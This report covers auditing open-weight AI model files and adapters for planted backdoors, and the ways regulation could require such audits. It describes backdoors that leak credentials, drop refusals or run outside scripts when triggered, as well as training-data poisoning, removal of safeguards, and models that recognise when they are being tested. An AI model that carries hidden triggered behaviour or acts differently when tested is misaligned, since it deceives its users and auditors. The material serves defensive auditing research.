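# Auditing AI model weights before release, and how the NIST AI RMF and the EU AI Act could cover it

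## Model weights, adapters and audits

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values. Companies, universities and hobbyists publish these files, and anyone who downloads one can run the model or change it. The usual check before release is output testing, in which a tester asks the model chosen questions and judges its replies. Some researchers want testers to examine the weights as well, because a model can answer every test question properly and still contain behaviour that somebody has hidden in it.

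### Weights and their release

A model's weights are the numbers it multiplies by in the long chain of multiplications and additions that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes them in its report on widely available weights as values the model learned in training to meet an objective its developers chose. A programmer can read an ordinary program's source code line by line, but an engineer can open a weights file, see every number in it and still have little idea what the model will do.

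Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, by training it further, usually on a much smaller and more specialised set of examples. It takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

Some developers keep their weights on their own servers and let customers query the model through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, which makes the model "open-weight". CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, lists OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind among the companies with open-weight models, and describes Hugging Face, a public hub where anyone can upload and download models, as a popular place to get them. Many of the models there are modified versions of someone else's. CBS News found more than 8,000 models on the site by searching for "abliterated",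 the industry term for a model stripped of its refusals.

The reason to check model weights before release is that release is nearly irreversible. A hub can delete a file, but as NTIA points out, people who have already downloaded it can keep sharing it elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party controls distribution. A developer can quickly fix a fault in a hosted model, but once the weights are published, the developer can only release a better version and hope that people switch.

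### Adapters

Full fine-tuning produces a second model as large as the first, which is awkward when the first takes up hundreds of gigabytes. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed low-rank adaptation, which needs less storage because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains only a small correction to them.

The weights sit in rectangular tables, or matrices. Call one of them W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may alter every entry, which amounts to adding a second matrix of the same size, ΔW. Hu and colleagues build that second matrix by multiplying two thin ones:

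ΔW = BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r, the rank, is much smaller than d or k. The product is also scaled by a constant, α/r, which sets how strongly the correction counts. During training W stays fixed while A and B change. B starts as all zeros, so ΔW is zero and the adapted model behaves exactly like the original until training changes B.

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072, or about 0.8% as many. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) gives the general rule that an adapter of rank r has r(d_in + d_out) trainable numbers in place of d_in × d_out, where d_in and d_out are the lengths of the matrix's input and output. If a model has 32 layers and the adapter corrects four matrices of this size in each, there are 128 pairs of B and A, with about 16.8 million numbers in all. At two bytes each,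 they take up about 34 megabytes, which is small enough to email in two or three pieces.

That file is the adapter. For GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the storage needed for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes by using rank 4 and adapting only two kinds of matrix. A hundred customised versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Adapters spread quickly, and by 2023 people had made hundreds of thousands of them for language and image models, according to *S-LoRA* (2023), a paper on running many adapters at once.

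Three things complicate the inspection of an adapter, even though it isolates what its maker changed. First, many different pairs of B and A give the same product (doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A leaves BA unchanged), so measurements of the two matrices separately may reflect only how the maker happened to store them. Second, an adapter does nothing without its base model, which may have problems of its own. Third, the maker can add BA into W and publish the sum. Hu and colleagues recommend this merging because the merged model runs as fast as the original, but it leaves a full-size file with no separate adapter. Someone who has the original base can subtract it to recover BA, at least up to rounding, but has to know which base to subtract.

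### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, called the trigger. Suppose someone trains an adapter that turns a general model into a recipe assistant, and mixes into the thousands of ordinary recipes a few hundred examples in which the user mentions a "copper kettle" and the reply ends with a remark about penguins. The finished assistant gives a decent recipe when a user asks for leek soup, but adds a remark about penguins if the user wants the soup made in a copper kettle. The phrase "copper kettle" is the trigger, and the penguin remark is the backdoor. A malicious developer could use the same method to make a coding assistant write insecure code whenever a particular company's name comes up.

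If a model has a backdoor triggered by the phrase "copper kettle", a tester who tries 10,000 recipe requests without that phrase will see a good recipe assistant. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) counts backdoors among the failures that tests of inputs and outputs do not reliably detect. Whatever makes the model respond to the phrase must be somewhere in the weights, so tests of the weights might find it. A tester can scan the stored numbers for signs of tampering, use the model's internals to work back to a trigger, or alter the weights and see what the model then produces. Experiments are needed to establish how often these tests succeed.

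Some concerns about released model files involve openly disclosed changes or future misuse rather than hidden behaviour. The names of the "abliterated" models on Hugging Face show that they have been altered. With a well-behaved open model, the concern may be that, as NTIA notes, hostile users can fine-tune away the safeguards and distribute the result. A file could pass a search for backdoors and still be easy to turn into a harmful model.

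### What makes a check an audit

People who write about AI use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences matter when a rule depends on them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. Verification is narrower and confirms whether a particular claim is true. The paper defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organisation meets the applicable standards.

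The international standards bodies ISO and IEC maintain an older vocabulary for industrial product testing. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as the "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled", which includes testing, inspection, certification and other activities. In an audit, the auditor gathers information and judges objectively how far the object meets the requirements. According to a note to the definition, those requirements must be defined before the audit begins. The process ends with a statement of conformity, called a declaration if the maker issues it and a certification if an independent body does.

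In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, much of what people call AI auditing is testing. A laboratory that runs a detector on an adapter and reports a suspicion score of 0.7 has tested the adapter. It has audited the adapter only if someone decided beforehand what score was acceptable, because an audit checks conformity to a set requirement.

ISO/IEC also sorts assessors by their interest in the result. The first party provides the object, the second has a user's interest in it, and the third is independent of the provider and has no such interest. A consultant whom the maker hires and controls still counts as first-party. The examples of second parties include regulators who protect consumers. A public hub is harder to classify. It distributes the adapter but did not make it, and ISO/IEC's examples of first parties include those who promote an object, so a hub's scan of the adapters it hosts might not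 count as independent.

### Frameworks, standards and laws

In a voluntary framework, the instruction "scan every adapter for backdoors before publishing it" is advice, and an organisation may follow it in its own way or ignore it. A technical standard makes it a procedure, with enough detail for two laboratories to do the same thing. A law makes it a duty, and an organisation that neglects it can face a penalty.

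Standards and laws are easy to confuse because one often relies on the other. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines a standard as a technical specification from a recognised standardisation body "with which compliance is not compulsory". Harmonised standards, which a European body writes at the European Commission's request to help apply EU law, are also optional. The Commission calls the standards for its AI law voluntary but decisive for legal certainty, since companies learn from them what to do and authorities learn what to look for.

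The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, one of the two documents that matter most for weight tests, is voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published it in January 2023. It groups these organisations' work under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Casper and colleagues cite it for its recommendations on audits of system design and reliable operation.

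The EU AI Act is binding law. It requires high-risk systems to go through a conformity assessment before they reach the market, as the Portuguese government explains in *Certification and Conformity Assessment*, and it sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

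If the framework or the Act is to cover weight tests properly, someone will have to write an audit standard that specifies four things: the object, the requirements, the method and the assessor. The first three come from ISO/IEC's definition of a conformity assessment scheme. The object could be the adapter file as uploaded, the adapter together with a named base model, or the merged result. A quantised copy, which stores the weights as less precise numbers to save space, is a different file, so a pass for the original does not automatically apply to it. The method has to name the test and its settings. The requirements have to include a pass mark, because ISO/IEC allows requirements to be quite general, and "free of backdoors" would let two competent laboratories reach opposite verdicts on the same file. The assessor might be the maker, the hub or an outside body.

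### Levels of access

An assessor's findings also depend on what the developer provides. The levels below follow Casper and colleagues, except for staff interviews, which come from Brundage and colleagues' much longer list of things an auditor might want.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | Test sets, attacks written by hand |
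| Partial internals ("grey-box") | Some inner information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Full weights ("white-box") | Weights, internal activity, the ability to fine-tune | All the kinds of weight test |
| Documents and staff ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, internal test results, interviews | Tracing a fault to its source, checking the developer's claims |

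The fourth row supplements the others rather than ranking above them, since an auditor may have the training records without the weights, or the weights without the records. Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. This would let an outsider run nearly every weight test on a model whose owner wants to keep it secret.

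Sources define the colour names in the table differently. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data in grey-box access. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), grey-box access covers a deployed system's logs, prompts and settings but not the base model's weights, which would rule out a weight test on that model. A law that required "grey-box access" would therefore leave unclear whether the auditor may fine-tune. It would be better for the law to state, as Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) propose in *Position Paper*, which part of the model is available, who may use it and what they may do with it (sample from it, inspect it, fine-tune it or modify it).

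*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) describes how a developer's internal teams may have full access to a model, while outside researchers can often only query it. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had little time as well, about a week. They list theft of the weights and reverse engineering among the risks to developers of white-box access, and suggest controlled interfaces or on-site work to reduce these risks.

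Those reasons are much weaker when the developer is about to publish the weights anyway, because the risk of a leak is a weak reason to keep an auditor from seeing a file that will soon be public. Brundage and colleagues wrote their proposals for closed-weight models and say that only some of them carry over to open ones, partly because the access problem is so different. On a public hub, the usual access problem is nearly reversed. The hub's operator has the complete adapter file from the moment of upload and can examine it without anyone's permission, but may know nothing about the training data and may know the developer only by a username, with no staff to interview.

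## The kinds of test that use a model's weights

A parameter-level test, or weight test for short, is any test that needs the model's weights. A tester can scan the stored numbers, work back from them to a trigger, alter the weights, or watch the model's internal activity while it runs. People often call all of this "white-box testing", but the procedures check for different things, and a clean result from one is weak evidence about what another would find.

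### Static weight analysis

Static weight analysis searches a model's weights for statistical signs of tampering. It was one of two main approaches in TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), defines the approach as one in which the tester runs no inputs through the model. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations often get theirs from vendors or public repositories and can see little of how they were trained.

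The tester needs the file and usually a reference set, a collection of models or adapters already known to be clean or tampered with. Suppose a hub wants to check the recipe adapter with the "copper kettle" backdoor. It picks a statistic of the correction BA, such as how much of its total size lies in a single direction, and computes it for 1,000 clean adapters. It then flags any new adapter that scores higher than at least 990 of them. The false positive rate, the share of clean adapters wrongly flagged, is then about 1 per cent, as long as new uploads resemble the reference set.

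The resulting score supports a claim such as "this adapter is more lopsided than 99 per cent of clean ones". A high score is a reason for suspicion, but nobody would learn about kettles or penguins from it, and a clean adapter with an unusual training recipe could score just as high. Reese and colleagues found that these methods were fast, took little compute, and worked best on smaller models with a reference set available. The methods were much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a trojan are too faint to detect statistically.

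### Analysis of internal activity

When a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. A tester with the weights can record these lists and look for patterns in them. One simple tool is a linear probe, which turns the activations at one layer into a single score:

s = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of the same length, and b is a constant. For a layer with 4,096 activations, the tester fits 4,097 numbers. The tester collects prompts on which the model shows the behavior of interest and prompts on which it does not, then chooses w and b so that s is high for the first group and low for the second. The tester can then use the probe to score new prompts. The TrojAI teams tried linear probing to detect trojans, alongside methods that look for anomalies in a model's attention patterns.

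For this kind of test, the tester needs the weights file and also has to run the model, choose prompts and, for a probe, find labelled examples. The test produces a score for each prompt, which supports the claim that the model's internal state on that prompt resembled its state on the labelled examples. That can be useful when the model's reply looks innocent. The score can also mislead, because if the bad examples all happened to be long prompts, the probe may have learned to detect long prompts.

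As in output testing, the tester may never happen to use the trigger. A probe could still help if the backdoor leaves some trace when the model processes ordinary prompts, but testers would need to check this by experiment for each kind of backdoor.

### Trigger inversion

In trigger inversion the tester works backwards from a behaviour to an input that sets it off. The tester first decides what to look for, for example a particular piece of insecure code, and then searches for a string of text that produces it across many ordinary prompts. In one common form, given prompts x₁ to xₙ and a suspect output y, the aim is to find a string t that makes this average as high as possible:

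(1/n) Σ log P(y | xᵢ, t)

P is the probability that the model gives y after a prompt with t added. With the weights, the tester can calculate how a small change to the input would alter P, and use that to choose which strings to try next. Without some guidance the search would be impractical, because a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces allows 10¹⁵ possible strings of three pieces.

Trigger inversion is hard to classify as a weight test because the tester confirms a trigger by typing it in and reading the reply. It counts as one because the search for the trigger needs the weights. Trying a million strings through a chat window would be output testing. Confirming triggers through the model's replies has a practical advantage, because a regulator who receives a trigger phrase such as "copper kettle" can try it on a hosted copy of the model without seeing the weights, which isn't possible with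 a static suspicion score.

A successful search is strong evidence, since anyone can reproduce the misbehaviour. An unsuccessful search is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one search, for one behaviour and with a limited amount of computing, found nothing. A tester looking for insecure code would probably have missed the penguins. Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, though it takes far more computing than static analysis. They are still pessimistic about today's large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is enormous and an attacker can use an abstract concept or the context of a conversation as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase.

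Finding a trigger does not prove that somebody planted it. The TrojAI teams found that models often develop "natural trojans" by learning false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these flaws much like deliberate ones. The origin of a flaw may therefore hardly matter when a hub is deciding whether to take down a file, but it matters a great deal when the hub is deciding whether to ban the uploader.

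### Tampering tests

A tampering test estimates what other people could make of the model after release. The tester fine-tunes or otherwise alters the weights, then measures what the altered copy can do. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a developer must consider a range of possible modified versions once weights are public, and worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before an open release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also makes malicious fine-tuning part of any worst-case assessment. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access to the model because tests of inputs and outputs, though useful, do not let an auditor assess the risks of modification.

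OpenAI ran the best-known test of this kind on gpt-oss, which it released with open weights in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes "malicious fine-tuning", in which OpenAI tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. For biology, it put together tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with a web browser available, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as an agent on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. The altered gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below "High" on its own scale of dangerous capability, but it may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models.

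OpenAI also had outsiders review the method. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made 17 recommendations. Of these, seven were about drawing out the model's full capability and six were about additional evaluations and benchmarks. METR classed six of the 17 as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory protocols, because it was the only one of four biology evaluations on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. OpenAI ran further fine-tuning experiments in response to the reviewers' comments. METR examined only whether the method could show that an attacker would reach the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

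A tampering test supports a claim of the form "with this data and this much computing, an attacker can get at least this far". A more skilled attacker might get further, and fine-tuning methods keep improving after release. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts downloads of the larger gpt-oss model at over 3 million a month from Hugging Face alone, so OpenAI could not have recalled the model if a later test had given a worse result. A tampering test also does not show whether a model has hidden behaviour, so OpenAI could have got exactly the same scores from a copy of gpt-oss with a copper-kettle backdoor.

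*The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, measures the safety gap, which it defines as the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. FAR.AI removed the safeguards from Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion weights and tested the models on biochemical and cyber tasks. The gap was wider in larger models, as one would expect if refusals block access to what a model has learned without removing it, because a small model has little dangerous knowledge to release.

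Casper, O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can use dozens of steps of fine-tuning to undo leading methods of safety training and "unlearning", which is meant to remove knowledge from a model. Inventors of defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples or more, but when other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best hold for only several hundred steps. Filtering the original training data seems to work better in some fields. The *Singapore Consensus* cites an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than methods applied after training did. Even so, an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. A model that lacks the knowledge can also use a textbook or scientific paper that someone puts in its prompt, so testers have good reason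 to give the altered model a web browser, as OpenAI did for biology.

There is no standard procedure yet, and the result depends heavily on the attack the tester chooses, because safeguards that hold against one attack can fail against another. Testing every combination of five learning rates, four lengths of training, three algorithms and five datasets takes 300 fine-tuning runs. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues list many other changes that can weaken a model's safety, including pruning (deleting some of the weights), quantisation, merging with another model and distillation (training a new model on the old one's answers). Laboratories also do not agree on how to measure an attacker's effort, and might use training steps, words of training text, computing power or hours of work. Without common tests, a developer could pick an attack that its safeguards happen to survive.

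Few developers report doing any of this. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported hostile fine-tuning tests from before release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, is a wider review of how developers evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It argues that existing practice mostly assumes a closed model, and it proposes four practices suited to open ones. Only one of 37 model families met all four, and most met none. RAND's summary lists the practices as PE1 to PE4 without describing them, so the figure is evidence that evaluation is thin in general but doesn't show how many developers ran a tampering test. The two papers share an author, Stephen Casper, so they are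 not wholly independent.

Tampering tests make the most sense for base models. A hub would gain little by running one on every adapter, since anyone who wants a harmful version of the base model can train their own adapter. If the uploaded adapter is itself the harmful modification, the tampering has already happened, so the hub can attach the adapter to its base model and measure what the pair can do.

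### Malware scans

A malware scan searches a file for executable code. Model files need one because developers have often distributed them in Pickle, a format that can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. In Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, researchers at the security company F5 Labs point out that attackers have used malicious model files to hide programs, and warn against treating a repository's scan as a guarantee of safety.

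This is not a weight test, even though the scanner opens the file that holds the weights, because the result would be the same if somebody replaced every weight with a random number. The copper-kettle adapter would pass if it were stored in a format that holds only numbers, since it would then contain no code. A good recipe assistant would fail if its file also contained a malicious program. When a hub marks a file as "scanned", users therefore need to know what the scan checked for.

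### Provenance and signatures

A provenance check confirms where a file came from and that nobody has changed it since. The usual tool is a cryptographic signature. The publisher runs the file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest. Changing even one weight changes the digest. The publisher then signs the digest with a private key. A user who downloads the file computes its digest and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches it. If it does, the file is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

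NVIDIA signs the models on its NGC hub, which it calls the first major model hub to offer this. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry group that includes Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Cisco. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes a verifiable record of a model's origin and of the changes people make to it, and leaves each user to decide whose statements to trust. It describes three levels. At the first, a signature establishes who signed the file and that it is intact. At the second, linked signatures connect a model to the things it depends on, which for an adapter would mean naming the exact base model. At the third, publishers attach structured statements that software can compare with a policy. A laboratory could use such a statement to record that the file with a given digest had passed a given weight test.

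A valid signature is not evidence of what the weights do. If someone plants a backdoor before the publisher signs, the backdoored file will still pass the signature check. The publisher may be the attacker, or may have built on a model that someone else had already tampered with. In an experiment described by Help Net Security, the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented graphics processor to put a backdoor into Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When the model ran inside a coding tool and the trigger appeared, it leaked the project's credentials. A check against an Alibaba signature would expose such a file if an attacker passed it off as Alibaba's original, but if the attacker published it as a new model with a new name and signature, it would pass a check against the new signature.

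A publisher's name also identifies who released a model, but not necessarily everything that went into it (Cisco, 2026). Cisco tried to recover this missing history by "fingerprinting" models, with one method that analyses a model's weights and another that tracks its behaviour. It reports that it could still detect signs of the earlier model after a different publisher had trained it further and released it under another family name. The first method is a weight test because it needs the weights, but it doesn't fit neatly into that category because it supports a claim about where the model came from. It could help trace a known fault, since backdoors can survive further training and re-release, but resemblance to a backdoored model doesn't prove that the backdoor is still there.

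### Provenance before behaviour

In October 2026 Microsoft and NVIDIA published joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models on their own machines. Scovetta (2026) announced it in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. The two companies sort the risks into five categories and 30 more specific types. They advise a company to "establish provenance before behavior", which means using signatures to confirm that it has the original file before testing what the model does. A company that uses an unsigned model should record the file's integrity as an open risk, Help Net Security reports.

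This order makes sense because a test result belongs to a particular file, and a company that does not know which file it has cannot rely on tests run by others on the original. Fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can also weaken its protections without affecting its performance on ordinary tasks, so a modified copy may be hard to recognise from its answers. Researchers at Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a lasting backdoor by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, that would be 1.4 million weights, which a statistical search might well miss. A digest would reveal a change to even one weight, provided there was a signed original to compare with.

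The guidance helps less when the publisher has backdoored the original model, because a company could confirm the signature, test the model's behaviour thoroughly and still miss the backdoor. Catching it would take static analysis, analysis of internal activity or trigger inversion, which fit between those two steps. The shared tools released since then seem to focus more on behaviour. On 1 December 2026 NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench, a suite for assessing and reducing model risks that it developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis now also uses the companies' list of risks in its public safety index, which tests models' outputs in response to harmful and legitimate requests.

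### Matching tests to risks

A developer or hub choosing among these checks has to start from the risk it is worried about.

| Check | What the tester needs | What comes out | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static weight analysis | The file, usually a reference set | A suspicion score | Tampering that leaves a statistical trace in the weights |
| Analysis of internal activity | The weights, prompts, often labelled examples | A score for each prompt | Misbehaviour that is visible inside the model but not in its replies |
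| Trigger inversion | The weights, a behaviour to look for, a lot of computing | A possible trigger that anyone can try | Backdoors and accidental flaws that a particular input sets off |
| Tampering test | The weights, training data, capability tests | The altered copy's abilities and the effort needed to reach them | Harmful modification after release |
| Malware scan | The file | A list of suspicious code | Code that runs when someone loads the file |
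| Provenance check | The file, a signature, the publisher's public key | A match or a mismatch | Substitution or alteration of the file after signing |

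## Whether testing outputs is enough

Output testing needs no access to the weights and costs less than most weight tests, so anyone who wants to make weight tests compulsory has to show what output testing misses. The case for a requirement rests on four premises:

1. A model's weights can hold harmful behaviour that ordinary tests do not bring out.
2. Testers cannot try enough inputs to find that behaviour from outputs alone.
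3. Weight tests can find it.
4. Requiring weight tests is practicable and worth the cost.

All four premises must hold to justify a requirement. Someone could accept the first two and still oppose one, because a backdoor that escapes output tests might also escape weight tests. The accuracy of existing detectors affects whether the third premise holds, and cost and access affect the fourth. The evidence on both premises comes later.

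### Backdoors planted in 2026

ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 in all to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model, leak a project's credentials when the trigger appeared. The final training run took about two and a half hours and cost about $8 of that total. According to ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, the backdoor worked on all 50 test prompts that contained the trigger, and the model responded correctly to all 50 that did not. Fifty prompts is a small test, since a backdoor that worked 94 per cent of the time would still work on all 50 about one time in twenty. The prompts without the trigger matter more to an auditor, because a tester who had only those would have found nothing wrong with the model.

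Digital Trends reported in July 2026 that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, had got an open-weight model to "reliably" write code that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. This reportedly took about an hour and cost under $100. The article does not name the model or make clear whether the flaw appeared only after a trigger. If it appeared in every answer, an ordinary code review might have caught it. Paxton-Fear also found larger models easier to compromise than smaller ones.

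The demonstration by Pillar Security and Fujitsu has the most careful measurements. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) made Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-Flash-Next stop refusing harmful requests when a trigger was present. They tested it on HarmBench and AdvBench, two sets of harmful requests for checking whether a model refuses, and trained a separate copy for each.

| Share of harmful requests that succeeded | HarmBench | AdvBench |
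|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |
| Without the trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |

A company that ran HarmBench as its safety check would have seen fewer than one harmful answer per hundred requests, while someone who knew the trigger would have got harmful answers to nearly half. Fogel and colleagues also built a very small model, with 14.2 million weights, in which they could study in detail how the backdoor worked. The trigger worked 96.6 per cent of the time in this model. When they restored the original values in the part of the model they had altered, the rate fell to 0.32 per cent or less, which is direct evidence that the weights held the behaviour.

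In November Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher at Microsoft, edited a handful of neurons in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and had it repair a server program. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that the model worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned a "connection refused" error, and the model told the computer to download and run an outside script. The trigger was the error rather than anything the user typed, so a tester who varied only the user's requests would have missed it unless such an error happened to come up. Papailiopoulos says that Anthropic's Claude worked out much of the technique on its own, which suggests that skill, like money, is becoming less of a barrier.

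An attacker may not need access to the weights file to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Davies and Gal (2025) summarise joint work with Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The work found that as few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could produce a backdoor. The number stayed about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much data. An honest developer could therefore publish a backdoored model without knowing it.

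These results leave little doubt that what the first premise describes is possible, but they do not show that it happens often. In every case the people reporting the backdoor had planted it, and most of them work for companies that sell security products. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) says that, as of July, there was no public evidence that anyone had deliberately poisoned a widely used open model. It is hard to know how reassuring this is, because Semgrep also argues that nobody can reliably detect such tampering.

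### Models that recognise tests

Ordinary tests could also fail without a planted trigger if a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) looked for it in 15 models from four families, with between 0.27 billion and 70 billion weights. The researchers fitted a linear probe at every layer of each model, using 203 prompts that suggested either a test or ordinary use, and then tried the probes on 400 different prompts. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random test prompt above a random prompt from ordinary use, where 0.5 is guessing. The distance of the best probe's score from 0.5 grew steadily with model size.

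The trend is less solid than the title suggests. Alibaba's Qwen models did not follow it, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis because there were signs that the models had been trained on some of the test material. A larger model also has more layers, so its best probe is chosen from more candidates, which could raise its score by chance. Some of the prompts used to fit the probes directly ask the model whether it knows it is being evaluated, so a probe could score well by detecting test-related words.

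More importantly, the experiment measured a signal inside the models but did not show that any of them changed their answers because of it. If a model did, the absence of a test would in effect be the trigger, and asking another million questions of the same kind would not reveal the change. A tester would have to make the test indistinguishable from real use or look inside the model.

### How long a search would take

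Suppose that a fraction p of requests would set off a hidden behaviour. If a tester draws n requests at random, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a random request has probability p of containing the trigger, the tester needs about 3/p requests for a 95 per cent chance of including it at least once. If one recipe request in 10,000 mentions a copper kettle, 30,000 requests are enough, and a computer can run those in an afternoon. But an attacker can choose a phrase that nobody would use by accident. Then p is practically zero, so random sampling is useless and the tester has to search for the phrase.

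Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible triggers multiplies by 100,000 for each token of length:

| Length of trigger | Possible strings | Time to try them all at a million a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 tokens | 10¹⁰ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 10¹⁵ | 32 years |
| 4 tokens | 10²⁰ | 3.2 million years |

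At a million tests a second, a tester would on average find a three-token trigger after 16 years, halfway through the search. That rate is optimistic. Even if each reply were only 50 tokens long, the model would have to produce 50 million tokens a second, and a program would have to recognise the bad replies. Recognising a remark about penguins is easy, but recognising a subtle security flaw is much harder.

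The calculation assumes that all strings of tokens are equally likely, which is too pessimistic if the attacker used ordinary language. The 20,000 most common English words form 400 million two-word phrases, including "copper kettle", and at the same speed a tester could try them all in under seven minutes. Trying all the three-word phrases would take about three months.

An estimate based on counting token strings is too optimistic if the trigger is not a fixed string. The security company AISLE put the same hidden behaviour into five open models, with one small fine-tune for each. Its paper *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* discusses triggers that are concepts, which the model has to infer from many small cues in its input. These are harder to train, because the model may learn the wrong cue, but when one works, testers have no phrase to search for. A count of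 token strings can't be used to estimate how long it would take to find such a trigger.

A network that has learned to respond to one phrase often responds to similar phrases too, so random guessing could set off a backdoor in much less than 32 years. How much less depends on how closely a guess must match the original phrase. If any two of the three tokens in the right places were enough, about 300,000 of the 10¹⁵ strings would work, and guessing at a million a second would find one in about an hour on average. If instead each token had ten variants that worked equally well (a capital letter, a plural, a misspelling), 1,000 strings would work and the average wait would be about 12 days.

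The search becomes easier still if a partly correct string makes the bad output slightly more likely and the tester can see the probabilities. The tester could then find the tokens one at a time, in at most 300,000 tries. A tester who sees only the finished replies may not be able to tell that a string is partly correct, because a small rise in the probability of a bad answer rarely changes what the model writes.

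In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Microsoft researchers Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report another way to shorten the search. They found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that created the backdoor, so a tester can sometimes get a model to leak them rather than guess blindly. They combine this with distinctive patterns that a trigger produces in the model's outputs and in its attention heads, the components that control which earlier words the model draws on. Examining the attention heads requires access to the model's internals. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner and describes testing for known behaviours as relatively straightforward by comparison.

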